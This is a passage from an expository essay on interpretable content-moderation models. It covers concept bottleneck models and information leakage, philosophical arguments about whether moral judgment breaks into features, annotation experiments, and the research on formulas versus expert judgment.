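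Clarity can detect a model that marks a threat in a comment that contains none, but it would not detect the code in the insult value, because the plain insults and the banter both contain insults. A model can therefore do well on one of the two measures and fail the other.

Tapli and colleagues tested linear concept models by replacing the concept list with nonsense. The models classified 100 kinds of animals and objects with over 85% accuracy whether the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. The researchers added the nonlinear step to their own models to prevent this. Anyone who reports a small accuracy gap for a linear CBM should first show that nonsense concepts give lower accuracy.

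Skirzyński and colleagues ran the test closest to the moderator's experience. On their drawings of robots, a label-free CBM with machine-made concept labels classified 71.9% correctly. After the researchers replaced all its concept values with the true ones, it classified only 53.6% correctly. To find out why, they gave the model its own concept predictions, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though rounding changed no concept from present to absent or back. The model had been relying on the exact probabilities, and any intervention destroyed the information in them. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets.

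When the concept labels were accurate, every design gained more from the true values than from its own rounded answers, even when the concept list left out some foot shapes. This supports using careful human labels. The rounding test also takes little work because it needs no true concept values, so a developer could run it on a moderation model before asking anyone to correct the model.

### Removing the extra information or giving it a place

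*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes a way to remove leakage. A value can predict a concept well while also encoding other things, and nothing in standard training discourages this. The paper adds a penalty on any information in a concept's representation that isn't relevant to that concept. Correcting a concept should then have the effect people expect. But with "insult" as the only concept, a model without leakage is back to 85 correct verdicts out of 100. Removing leakage exposes the accuracy lost to an incomplete concept list but doesn't restore it.

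Havasi and colleagues propose a side channel for the information that the named concepts miss. Their model learns a few unnamed yes-or-no concepts alongside the named ones, which makes the named ones less likely to carry anything extra. Developers can switch the channel off. A small additional network then estimates which unnamed values usually go with the named ones, and the model uses those estimates instead of taking unnamed information from the input. Comparing the two modes shows how much the model depends on the channel and gives an estimate of the completeness score. Tapli and colleagues object that with the channel on, part of each decision no longer rests on concepts that people can understand.

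A concept embedding model goes further and lets every concept carry extra information by design. It replaces the single number for a concept with a vector, often of 16 numbers. For each input the encoder produces one vector cᵢ⁺ for "present" and another cᵢ⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p̂ᵢ:

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ cᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) cᵢ⁻.

To correct a concept, a person sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Both vectors depend on the input, so a "fur" vector can still contain signs that the animal is a cat. During training, a program also corrects concepts at random so the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

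These models can stay accurate with an incomplete list, but the extra information does not always help with new cases. Skirzyński and colleagues tested one on robots with a kind of foot missing from the training data. A simple classifier trained on the vectors of those robots could tell pointed feet from flat ones 99% of the time, so the vectors contained the foot shape. Classifiers trained on the familiar robots, as the label predictor had been, were right between 30% and 90% of the time. Even after perfect corrections, none of the designs they tried made up for the missing concept well enough to beat an opaque network.

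### The defence of benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the field should stop trying to eliminate leakage. When the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot be fully accurate, and user studies suggest that people value accuracy over interpretability. The field should instead aim to let the missing information through without making corrections to the concepts less effective.

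The representation of each concept consists of a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when a person corrects the concept, and a residual Rᵢ, which does not. R stands for all the residuals together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions.

Sufficiency requires that I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C), which means the residuals R contain nearly all the information in the input X that is relevant to the decision Y and missing from the named concepts C. For the invented comments, with "insult" as the only concept, the residuals would have to show which comments are banter and which are threats.

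Localization requires that I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), meaning that the part a person can correct must add about as much information about the decision as the true concept adds beyond the other true concepts. If the residual also recorded whether the comment contained an insult, the correctable part would add nothing and the label predictor could ignore it, so a moderator's corrections might have no effect.

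Espinosa Zarlenga's training method adds a loss under full intervention,

L_int = average over the training examples of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

For each example, the encoder processes the input as usual. The program then replaces every concept with its true value, leaves the residuals unchanged, and penalises the model if the resulting decision is wrong. Independent training is the limiting case in which this penalty outweighs every other loss term.

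A short derivation connects the loss to sufficiency. With the best possible label predictor, the average penalty is H(Y|C,R), which equals H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). H(Y|C) is a property of the data that training cannot change, so reducing the penalty means increasing the information R provides about the decision beyond what the concepts provide. The proof assumes that corrections already change only the concept part, so it cannot show that training produces localization. Espinosa Zarlenga instead relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution that works, which would make it unnecessary to encode "insult" again in the residual when its true value is always available.

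Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an otherwise opaque network with this loss and no penalty for wrong concepts, overwriting 22 of its internal values with true concepts during training. After training, the values the network computed itself in those 22 positions predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

The main test used the bird photographs with only 7 of the 28 groups of attributes, chosen at random, which left 22 concepts instead of 112. It compared a strict model, an independent CBM, with a leaky hybrid whose label predictor received the 22 concept values and 500 unnamed activations. Trained with the full-intervention loss, the hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for the strict model. The hybrid's concept values were about as good, with an average AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%, and correcting them raised its accuracy further.

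Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model's label predictor gave to each species. On average, the hybrid and the strict model had 4.31 of the five in common. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting point had 4.45 in common, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss had 2.01 in common with the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who call the strict model interpretable would not say the same of the hybrid.

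One answer is that none of these measures shows what the 500 unnamed activations encode. The concept scores cover only the named values. The weight comparison covers the largest weights individually, but many small contributions can add up to more than a few large ones. Five concepts with a weight of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' score, whereas 500 activations with a weight of 0.1 can add 50 if each reaches 1. The accuracy figures show that the hybrid was right where the strict model was wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs, which suggests that the unnamed activations matter a great deal.

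Espinosa Zarlenga describes these measures as proxies and uses them because earlier studies judged concept models by them. The paper argues that critics must define interpretability before anyone can test whether it has been lost. But one testable definition is whether a person can work out the model's decision from the displayed concepts, and Saralajew and colleagues ran a similar reconstruction check on bird models. The strict model meets this definition by construction, but the hybrid generally will not.

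The paper anticipates something like this objection and argues that even a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions when its list of attributes is incomplete. That seems wrong about the model, because although twenty-two attributes may not explain why a bird is a particular kind of gull, they fully determine why the strict model called it one, even mistakenly. The hybrid is mostly right but only partly explains its decisions, while the strict model fully explains its decisions but is wrong more than half the time. The hybrid is plainly more useful for a field guide. In moderation, however, its unnamed activations might encode friendly banter or the writer's dialect, and an auditor would need to know which.

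With the extra loss, hybrids and concept embedding models also responded well to corrections on four tasks beyond this set of birds, including one that used only 9 of 85 animal attributes. On a scene dataset with about 20 images per class, the unnamed activations tended to memorise the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore tried switching off a random 75% of these activations at each training step, to make the label predictor rely more on the named concepts.

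### When the inputs change

Correcting the concepts while leaving the residual in place does not fix problems in the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, demonstrated this by adding random noise to bird photographs and then correcting the concepts. In a standard CBM, the label predictor receives the same fixed numbers after a full correction whether the photograph was clean or noisy, so the noise no longer affects the prediction. A concept embedding model remained significantly less accurate on the noisy photographs even after the researchers had corrected every concept. Its vectors still came from the noisy input, and the label predictor had not been trained on vectors like them.

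The researchers call this leakage poisoning. It undermines corrections where they would be most useful, for instance on a grainy x-ray that a radiologist can still read but the model cannot. They propose that, at minimum, a model with some of its concepts corrected should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only those corrected values. This standard is hard to meet for a model that relies on the residual to make up for an incomplete list of concepts.

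Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed their own model to use the residual only when the input looks familiar. Each concept has vectors for "present" and "absent" that are the same for every input. The model adds to them a residual multiplied by 1 − H(p̂ᵢ), where H is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. The factor is 0 at a probability of 0.5, which removes the residual, and about 0.71 at 0.95. This works to the extent that the encoder's predictions become less certain when inputs change, as they did with the noisy bird images. The researchers report better accuracy than earlier designs on both familiar and altered inputs.

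Changes in language may be harder to notice than noise in a photograph. If a group of users starts making threats in a new code, the encoder may confidently give "threat" a probability of 0.02. The factor is then 0.86, so most of the residual stays in the calculation, even though the model has never encountered this kind of comment. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage* accepts that such safety concerns are legitimate.

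## The case that normative judgment does not break into features

So far, incomplete lists of concepts have looked like a practical problem, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every feature that will matter. Two philosophers give reasons to think that for moral verdicts the problem is also one of principle. Jonathan Dancy argues that the same feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. If he is right, a label predictor that adds up weighted concepts will get some verdicts wrong. John McDowell makes a separate claim, often presented alongside Dancy's, that no set of rules captures what a morally competent person knows. That would mean any list of concepts people could write down will eventually fail, however the label predictor combines them.

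### Features that change sides

Dancy calls his view the holism of reasons and sets it out in *Moral Particularism*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry first published in 2001. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Wiping the sweat from a man's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it if he is torturing someone.

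Dancy's opponents think that if a feature matters, it always counts in the same direction. The British philosopher W. D. Ross held, for example, that having promised to do something is always some reason to do it, even when other reasons outweigh it. According to a review in the TLS, Dancy calls the additive picture the "kitchen-scales model" because it treats good as something that can be weighed like food. A label predictor that computes a weighted sum works the same way. In the moderator's example, an insult added 4 to the score whatever else the comment contained.

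An invented example shows where the scales fail. A cheerful comment is fine in an ordinary discussion thread but offensive under a death notice, where condolences would be fine. Those same condolences would be mockery in an ordinary thread, for example as a reply to someone's holiday photographs.

| Comment | Ordinary thread | Under a death notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheerful | fine | offensive |
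| Condolences | offensive | fine |

As with hostile words and irony, no weighted sum with a threshold gets all four combinations right. If the four cases are equally common, an additive rule gets at most three quarters of the verdicts right. One more term is enough to get all of them. Let c be 1 for condolences and 0 for a cheerful comment, let d be 1 under a death notice and 0 elsewhere, and flag the comment if this score is above 0:

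−1 + 2c + 2d − 4cd.

The term cd is an interaction, which is present only when both concepts are.

The list of concepts in this example is complete, so the loss comes entirely from the label predictor. But neither concept predicts the verdict on its own, because half of the condolences are offensive and so are half of the comments under death notices. A developer who screened candidate concepts one at a time and kept only those that correlate with the verdict would discard both.

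The four groups aren't equally common in real comments. If only 5 comments in 1,000 are mocking condolences, an additive rule can misjudge all 5 and still be right 99.5% of the time. Holism can therefore be true even when an additive rule loses almost no measured accuracy, but the rule would give no protection to the people who receive those 5 comments.

Reversal rules out additive label predictors, but it doesn't rule out judging from a list of features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. That a remark is funny is often a reason to make it, but if it is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all. The humour counts when the audience is receptive, and counts for more when the mood is unduly sombre. A label predictor can express each of these effects with an interaction term if offence, audience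 and mood are among its features. Some defenders of moral principles make the same point with Kant, who arguably thought that advancing someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the act is consistent with the moral law. On that reading, the importance of happiness varies from case to case, but a principle governs how it varies. The philosopher Graham Oddie has built a small model of value that is completely holistic and still follows principles that can be written down.

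Holism also gives no more reason to worry about verdicts than about facts. In one of Dancy's examples, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy uses such cases to argue that moral reasons work like all other reasons. If so, a bird classifier needs interaction terms as much as a moderation model does.

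Dancy replies to people who keep adding conditions by distinguishing reasons from enabling conditions, which have to hold for something to be a reason. Suppose someone claims that a promise is always a reason to act and, faced with counterexamples, narrows this to a promise to do something that isn't immoral, and then to such a promise made without duress. The list of conditions may end somewhere, but the absence of duress is still an enabling condition, not a reason to keep the promise. A model can get the verdicts right despite this distinction, but the distinction affects what an auditor can learn from the model. In the formula above, "condolences" raises the score by 2 in an ordinary thread and lowers it by 2 under a death notice, so no single number describes how much the word weighs in the model's decisions.

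### Competence without a code

McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) starts with a kind person, who can be relied on to behave kindly when the situation calls for it. McDowell describes this reliability as a sensitivity, something like a perceptual capacity. A reliably kind person has to notice more than other people's feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that someone else has a right, and indulging those feelings would be wrong. Kindness therefore can't be separate from sensitivity to fairness, and McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of one complex sensitivity.

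McDowell, following Aristotle, thinks that no reasonably adult moral outlook can be reduced to a set of principles. However subtle the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them, and not because that person has had a change of heart. A ranking drawn up in advance can't settle conflicts between considerations either. Someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters here, without consulting a table that ranks friendship above parties. In other cases one consideration removes another altogether. When a courageous person faces a danger that has to be faced, McDowell says, the risk is "silenced", meaning that it no longer counts as any reason to run away.

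The deepest part of the argument concerns rules in general and comes from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000. Those answers are compatible with every possible continuation, including 1,004, 1,008. People rightly expect 1,002, but McDowell denies that their confidence is justified by a hidden mechanism in the pupil's mind that guarantees the next step. People continue the series the same way because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. If that is true even of arithmetic, consistent moral judgment doesn't need a formula either.

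This argument removes a reason to believe that a formula must exist, but it doesn't prove that none does. For that, McDowell relies mostly on how implausible a complete moral code looks to someone without a theory to defend, which is a fair appeal to experience but leaves room for disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterargument from Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. If some people judge new situations reliably, they argue, a finite number of features must matter, and other features must determine in regular ways when those features count, because otherwise there would be no pattern for these people to detect. Critics answer that even wise people are less reliable than this argument requires in situations unlike any they have met. Others hold positions in between. Richard Holton has suggested that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no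 finite set of principles explains them all. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002), Garrett Cullity defends the weaker view that some features count for an action in some cases and against it in others, while other features always count the same way.

A CBM can handle silencing, because an interaction term can set the weight of danger to zero. But the exceptions may never run out. A rule against joking under a death notice needs an exception for a comedian who asked for jokes. That exception needs its own exception when someone jokes about the comedian's drinking while his daughter is reading the thread. A developer can add a concept for each case, but k yes-or-no concepts have 2^k possible combinations, or 1,024 for ten concepts and more than a million for twenty. If exceptions can depend on any combination, the dataset will be too small for the model to learn them,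 and the rule will be too long for an auditor to read, well before anyone finds out whether the list of exceptions ends.

A high score on a fixed set of test cases can't refute McDowell, because some finite list of features will always sort a finite number of cases correctly. A better test is to freeze the list and measure the model's errors on kinds of comment that appeared later. Errors should stay low if the list has captured a finite pattern, but keep appearing if McDowell is right.

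To count against bottlenecks in particular, McDowell's claim about moral judgment has to be that it can't be matched by rules that people could state and then apply mechanically. If the claim covered every finite procedure, it would rule out opaque networks too, along with every other computer program. A CBM contains a rule of the kind people could state only in its label predictor. Its concept encoder learns from examples, like McDowell's pupils, who see what to do in a few cases, hear some talk about why, and then go on to new cases by themselves. The design lets a developer make "cruel" or "demeaning" a concept and leave the part of the judgment that nobody can codify to the encoder. McDowell explains the pupils' success by their shared human nature, which an encoder lacks, so whether it would handle new cases as they do has to be tested by experiment.

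The uncodifiability claim therefore leaves developers with a choice. They can use descriptive concepts such as "contains an obscene word" and accept that the list will not account for some verdicts. Or they can use concepts that already contain moral judgment and accept that the auditor sees only the result of that judgment.

The philosopher Selim Berker raises an objection to keeping the language of reasons while giving up the rules. As Berker (2007) describes them, particularists deny that there is a finite account either of when a feature gives rise to a reason or of how reasons combine into a verdict. Berker argues that someone who denies both has no coherent notion of a reason left. Saying that a feature counts in favour of an act requires some idea of how it affects the verdict. The same goes for an explanation such as "the model removed this comment partly because it was an insult".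 If the contribution of an insult depended on everything else in the comment, in no pattern that anyone could state, the reader would learn very little from that explanation.

### Asking about features and asking about rules

The philosophers' examples show what can happen, but not how often. Balagopalan and colleagues measured something related, using four invented codes modelled on real ones. Each code forbids three features, and an object with any of them breaks the code.

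| Code | Forbidden features | How far feature reports exceeded direct verdicts, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in a block of flats | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
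| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. They recruited 3,373 workers in all on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the descriptive condition, 20 people per object said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person reported at least one feature. In the normative condition, 20 other people read the code, said whether the object broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. In all four settings, the researchers counted more violations in the descriptive condition, although the two procedures should logically agree.

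The researchers also compared the two groups of 20 on each object separately. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among contentious meals, where at least a fifth of the feature-based labels disagreed with the rest, the share was 63%.

The statistical test can mark up to 5% of objects as different by chance alone, so the 3.5% figure for comments is no evidence that any particular comment gets a different verdict. Ignoring direction, the two groups differed by about 10 points on a typical comment, but two random groups of 20 from the same population would differ by about that much on average if one person in five sees a violation. The solid finding for comments is the one-sided shift across all 2,000 of them, which chance cannot explain but which was under 8 points. The large effects were in meals and dogs.

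The researchers also tested whether a lack of context explained the descriptive condition's results, since a skirt can be short for an office but not for a party. In a third condition, people answered the same feature questions after reading that the clothes should suit an office or school, the meals should be "healthy and wholesome", the dogs should fit small indoor spaces, and the comments should be respectful. On average, their answers still differed significantly from direct verdicts in every setting. The added context made no significant difference to the feature reports for meals and dogs. For comments, it seems to have increased the disagreement, as the share with a significant difference from direct verdicts rose from about 4% to 10%.

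The same gap appeared in models trained on the two kinds of label. Tested against people's direct verdicts, models trained on feature reports were less accurate and flagged too much. Their accuracy fell by as much as it did when the researchers corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarded 50% to 95% of the data. On comments, replacing a smaller language model with a larger one, both trained on feature reports, gained 2.1 points, while training the smaller one on direct verdicts instead gained 5.5 points. Results for comments varied a lot between runs, however.

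### Does this make judgment holistic?

Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that normative judgment is holistic and does not split neatly into finding the facts and applying a rule, but their data support a more modest conclusion.

The experiment compares two ways of collecting labels and does not test a bottleneck. None of their models was a CBM, because each network predicted the verdict and the three features side by side instead of computing the verdict from the features. A CBM with a trained label predictor might even correct for part of the gap between direct verdicts and feature reports. Suppose direct verdicts on meals always ran 15 points below the feature reports. The researchers' fixed rule in effect flags a meal when 50% of people would report a forbidden feature, but a model could raise that cut-off to 65% and match the majority verdict every time. Changing the cut-off cannot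 correct for a gap that varies from one object to the next, and with only 20 people per group it is hard to tell how much of that variation is real.

The rule itself produces some of the extra violations. A single reported feature is enough for a violation, so errors add up as they did with the Sudoku grid. If three features are each wrongly and independently reported 10% of the time, 27% of harmless cases will be judged violations. This can't be the whole explanation, because people in the descriptive condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. But the rule makes small differences in feature reports into larger differences in violations. If knowing the rule cut false reports from 10% to 5% per feature, the rate of wrongly found violations would drop from 27% to 14%.

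So why would people see less obscenity in the same comment once they know the rule? The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt, because a wrong accusation may harm someone while a wrong description is just a mistake. This idea has a simple form. Let p be how sure a person is that the feature is present, and suppose that accusing wrongly is r times as bad as excusing wrongly. The expected cost of saying "yes" is r(1 − p) and the expected cost of saying "no" is p, so it makes sense to say "yes" only when

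p > r / (1 + r).

For a purely factual question, r is 1 and the cut-off is 50%. If a wrong accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, r is 2 and the cut-off is 67%. Someone who is 60% sure that a lunch is high in sugar would then answer yes when asked whether it is high in sugar, but no when asked whether it breaks the rule.

This explanation fits a shift that runs mostly in one direction, appears in nearly every feature and, at least for the photographs, is largest in borderline cases. It also doesn't require holistic judgment, because people could be judging each feature separately, with a stricter standard of proof, and then applying the code exactly as written. If so, the labelling question was wrong, and there is no problem with the features themselves.

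The normative condition can't settle whether people do this, because the same people gave the verdict and named the features. Someone who has decided to let a comment stay up is unlikely to then mark it as obscene. Balagopalan and colleagues cite research by Keith Holyoak and others in which people's view of ambiguous evidence moved towards the verdict they were forming. They found no significant change in verdicts when they asked about the features first, but even then each person answered both questions with the code in view. Feature labels from this condition may therefore partly reflect the verdict. If they do, a CBM trained on them could score very well, but its "obscene language" value would partly mean "someone thought this should be removed", even if the encoder itself leaked nothing.

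A cleaner experiment would show everyone the code, ask each group about only one feature, and collect verdicts from a separate group. None of the three conditions does this. If the single-feature answers, combined by the rule, matched the verdicts, the judgment would break into features. If the combined answers still overstated violations after the effect of compounding was removed, the case for holism would be much stronger.

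The design also does little to test the philosophers' claims, because the codes have no exceptions or reversals and the researchers deliberately avoided features that depend on someone's intentions. Judgment should split into features easily under these conditions, so it is striking that the simplest way of splitting it failed. However, the researchers picked objects in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, and borderline cases are probably much rarer among ordinary comments or meals.

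It remains open whether the facts should be settled before the verdict or after it. Juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact, and the justices of the US Supreme Court vote before one of them writes the reasons. If a platform wants its model to decide as these bodies do, verdicts given directly are the right training target. But common practice doesn't show that the facts should come second. In some forecasting tasks, fixed rules do better than the experts who prefer to judge the whole case at once.

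### How much the instructions matter

Other experiments have varied the instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

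| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is (P − E) / (1 − E), where P is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because most posts get the same label, chance would produce about 67% agreement in the first group, so the observed 73.9% is not impressive. The group with the short definition did no better, which suggests that asking about "criteria" has little effect until someone writes the criteria out, and that without written criteria people apparently fall back on their own views.

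Balagopalan and colleagues argue that Röttger and colleagues ask only for descriptive judgments, since even the detailed guidelines define hate speech and do not require a judgment about whether someone broke a rule. The line is hard to draw here, because asking whether a post meets the criteria in a content policy is very close to asking whether it violates the policy.

The middle row of the table matters most for the debate about codes. Twenty people with the same written guidelines gave nearly the same answers, so a code can carry a judgment from one person to another. McDowell could accept this, because a code may make people consistent and still give verdicts that strike them as wrong. The experimenters did not ask the guided group whether they agreed with their labels. Röttger and colleagues concede that no guidelines cover every case. They also mention that the guidelines for Facebook's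 moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Even a document that long, with so many concepts, leaves moderators to fill gaps with their own judgment.

Still, the experiment separates two aims a developer might have. Röttger and colleagues distinguish datasets that survey people's different beliefs from datasets that encode one chosen belief. If a company wants its own policy applied, the policy is the standard, and holism in ordinary moral thought matters only where the policy contains exceptions. A company that wants to know what its users find hateful needs their direct verdicts, including the disagreements.

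Even when annotators follow guidelines, datasets rarely record which guideline led to which label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators report this for every item. A CBM could then use concepts tied to the written policy, and reviewers could trace a disputed label to a particular clause. But if annotators reached a verdict first and then looked for a clause to support it, these records would have the same weakness as the reasons in the normative condition.

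### What giving reasons does to a judgment

Collecting concept labels can also change the judgment that a developer wants to model. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate strawberry jams. The ratings of students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam had a correlation of 0.11 with expert tasters' rankings, compared with 0.55 for students who did not.

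Their second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, is closer to concept labelling. Some students analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups then made choices that matched expert opinion less well than a control group's did. According to Wilson and Schooler, looking for reasons draws attention to criteria that are easy to name but not very important, while rating many attributes makes the options look more alike. A labeller who fills in twenty concept values before giving an overall verdict is in much the same position as the students who rated everything.

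In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks warn against reading too much into the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have been describing faint memories. They may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just given, in case someone was checking for consistency. In an early version, students who gave reasons straight after tasting each jam agreed better with the experts, but there were only five of them. Taste is also unusually hard to put into words. That objection is weaker for comments, which are already in words, though their tone can be hard to describe too.

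Later research partly supports the finding. When the psychologist Nalini Ambady had people judge teachers from short clips, those who had to report their reasons did much worse than those who judged immediately, after a distraction, or after a delay. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made a more ambitious claim, that people choose better between complicated options after a few minutes of distraction because the mind keeps working unconsciously. In one of their studies, 60% of distracted participants picked the best of four cars, against 25% of those who thought it over. Many other researchers, including Newell and Shanks, could not reproduce this, and a large experiment with almost 400 participants found no advantage for distraction. These failed replications don't overturn the finding that listing reasons can change a judgment, though the jam study doesn't show that gut feelings are wise.

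Whether the change is for the worse depends on the standard. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) grant that a person's attitude after listing reasons might be better informed and less impulsive, although they suspect that it often isn't. Researchers could compare students' jam ratings with those of trained tasters, but no such panel exists for offensive comments. If a labeller finds a joke harmless but decides it is demeaning after working through a list of features, the list may have distorted the verdict or corrected it. A developer can at least keep concept labels separate from overall verdicts by collecting them from different people.

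## The case that explicit features should replace holistic judgment

When people's overall verdicts differ from what a list of features implies, McDowell would fault the list, but a long tradition in psychology holds that overall judgment is inconsistent and swayed by irrelevant details. A model that departs from that judgment may therefore only be leaving out mistakes, and a moderation model that matches its moderators' decisions 85% of the time could be better than one that matches them 95% of the time. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts with high-stakes cases would sometimes do better to follow a formula that a smart eight-year-old could work out.

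### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed studies that compared clinical prediction, in which an expert forms an overall impression from information such as a person's test scores and grades, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the numbers. The formulas usually predicted better. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that at most 5% of 136 studies had favoured the experts.

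In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes attributed the pattern to experts being good at choosing and coding features but bad at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival time, but a formula fitted to the features the same doctors had coded did predict it. This setup resembles a CBM, with the doctors as the concept encoder and the formula as the label predictor.

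Dawes's more surprising claim is about the weights. A proper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible. An improper one uses weights chosen another way, such as by intuition or at random, or weights that are all equal. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four comparisons Dawes reports. All the formulas use standardised features, so test scores and grades are on the same scale. The random weights vary in size but always have the right sign.

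| Outcome | Average judge | Formula fitted to the judge's own verdicts | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
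| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the average judge in every row. Some of these were weak comparisons, since the judges who predicted grades were graduate students. The admissions committee's 0.19 in the last row comes from only 23 students, so chance could easily have moved it by 0.2 in either direction. But the clinical psychologists in the first row were trained for the task, and only 5 of the 29 did better than equal weights.

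### Why equal weights do so well

Adding features up cancels some of their individual errors. Suppose there are M standardised features, with an average correlation of r with the outcome and an average correlation of s with one another. The correlation between their plain sum and the outcome is

M r / √(M + M(M − 1)s).

With five features, r = 0.3 and s = 0.2, this is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, well above the 0.3 that a typical feature achieves alone. The sum can't do worse than the average feature, because s is at most 1.

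The exact weights also matter less than one would expect. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, although the first gives Y four times the relative weight. Fitted weights may even do worse than equal ones on new cases, because they partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes advises having at least 15 to 20 cases per feature before fitting weights. Equal weights did slightly better in the grades study, which had 90 students and ten features, while fitted weights did clearly better in the diagnosis study, which had 861 patients and 11 features.

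These facts explain why equal weights come close to the best weights, but not why the expert does worse. The missing piece is inconsistency, which psychologists measure with the lens model. It compares an expert's verdicts with two formulas based on the same features, one fitted to the outcomes and the other to the verdicts. The correlation between verdicts and outcomes is

G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²).

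R_e is how well the features predict the outcome, and R_s is how closely the expert's verdicts follow the expert's own formula. G is how closely the two formulas agree. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, so it is high when experts depart from their own formula for good reasons.

Suppose R_e is 0.6 and the expert weighs the features sensibly but inconsistently, so that G is 0.95 and R_s is 0.75. If C is zero, the expert's verdicts correlate at 0.43 with the outcome. An equal-weight formula with the same G reaches 0.57 because it always applies the same weights. The expert would need a C of about 0.27 to match it.

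If good judges have the insight that holists credit them with, it should appear in C, the lens model's term for valid judgment that a linear combination of features doesn't capture. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) reports that earlier research usually finds C to be zero or very small. When experts give a feature unusual weight in a particular case, they are mostly adding noise.

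This also explains the third column of the table. A formula fitted to a judge's own verdicts generally predicts better than the judge, because it applies the judge's policy consistently. A label predictor trained on moderators' verdicts should benefit in the same way. But an opaque network should too, because it also averages over many verdicts and always gives the same comment the same answer. The finding is a reason to prefer either kind of model to a tired moderator, but it doesn't favour the bottleneck over the opaque network.

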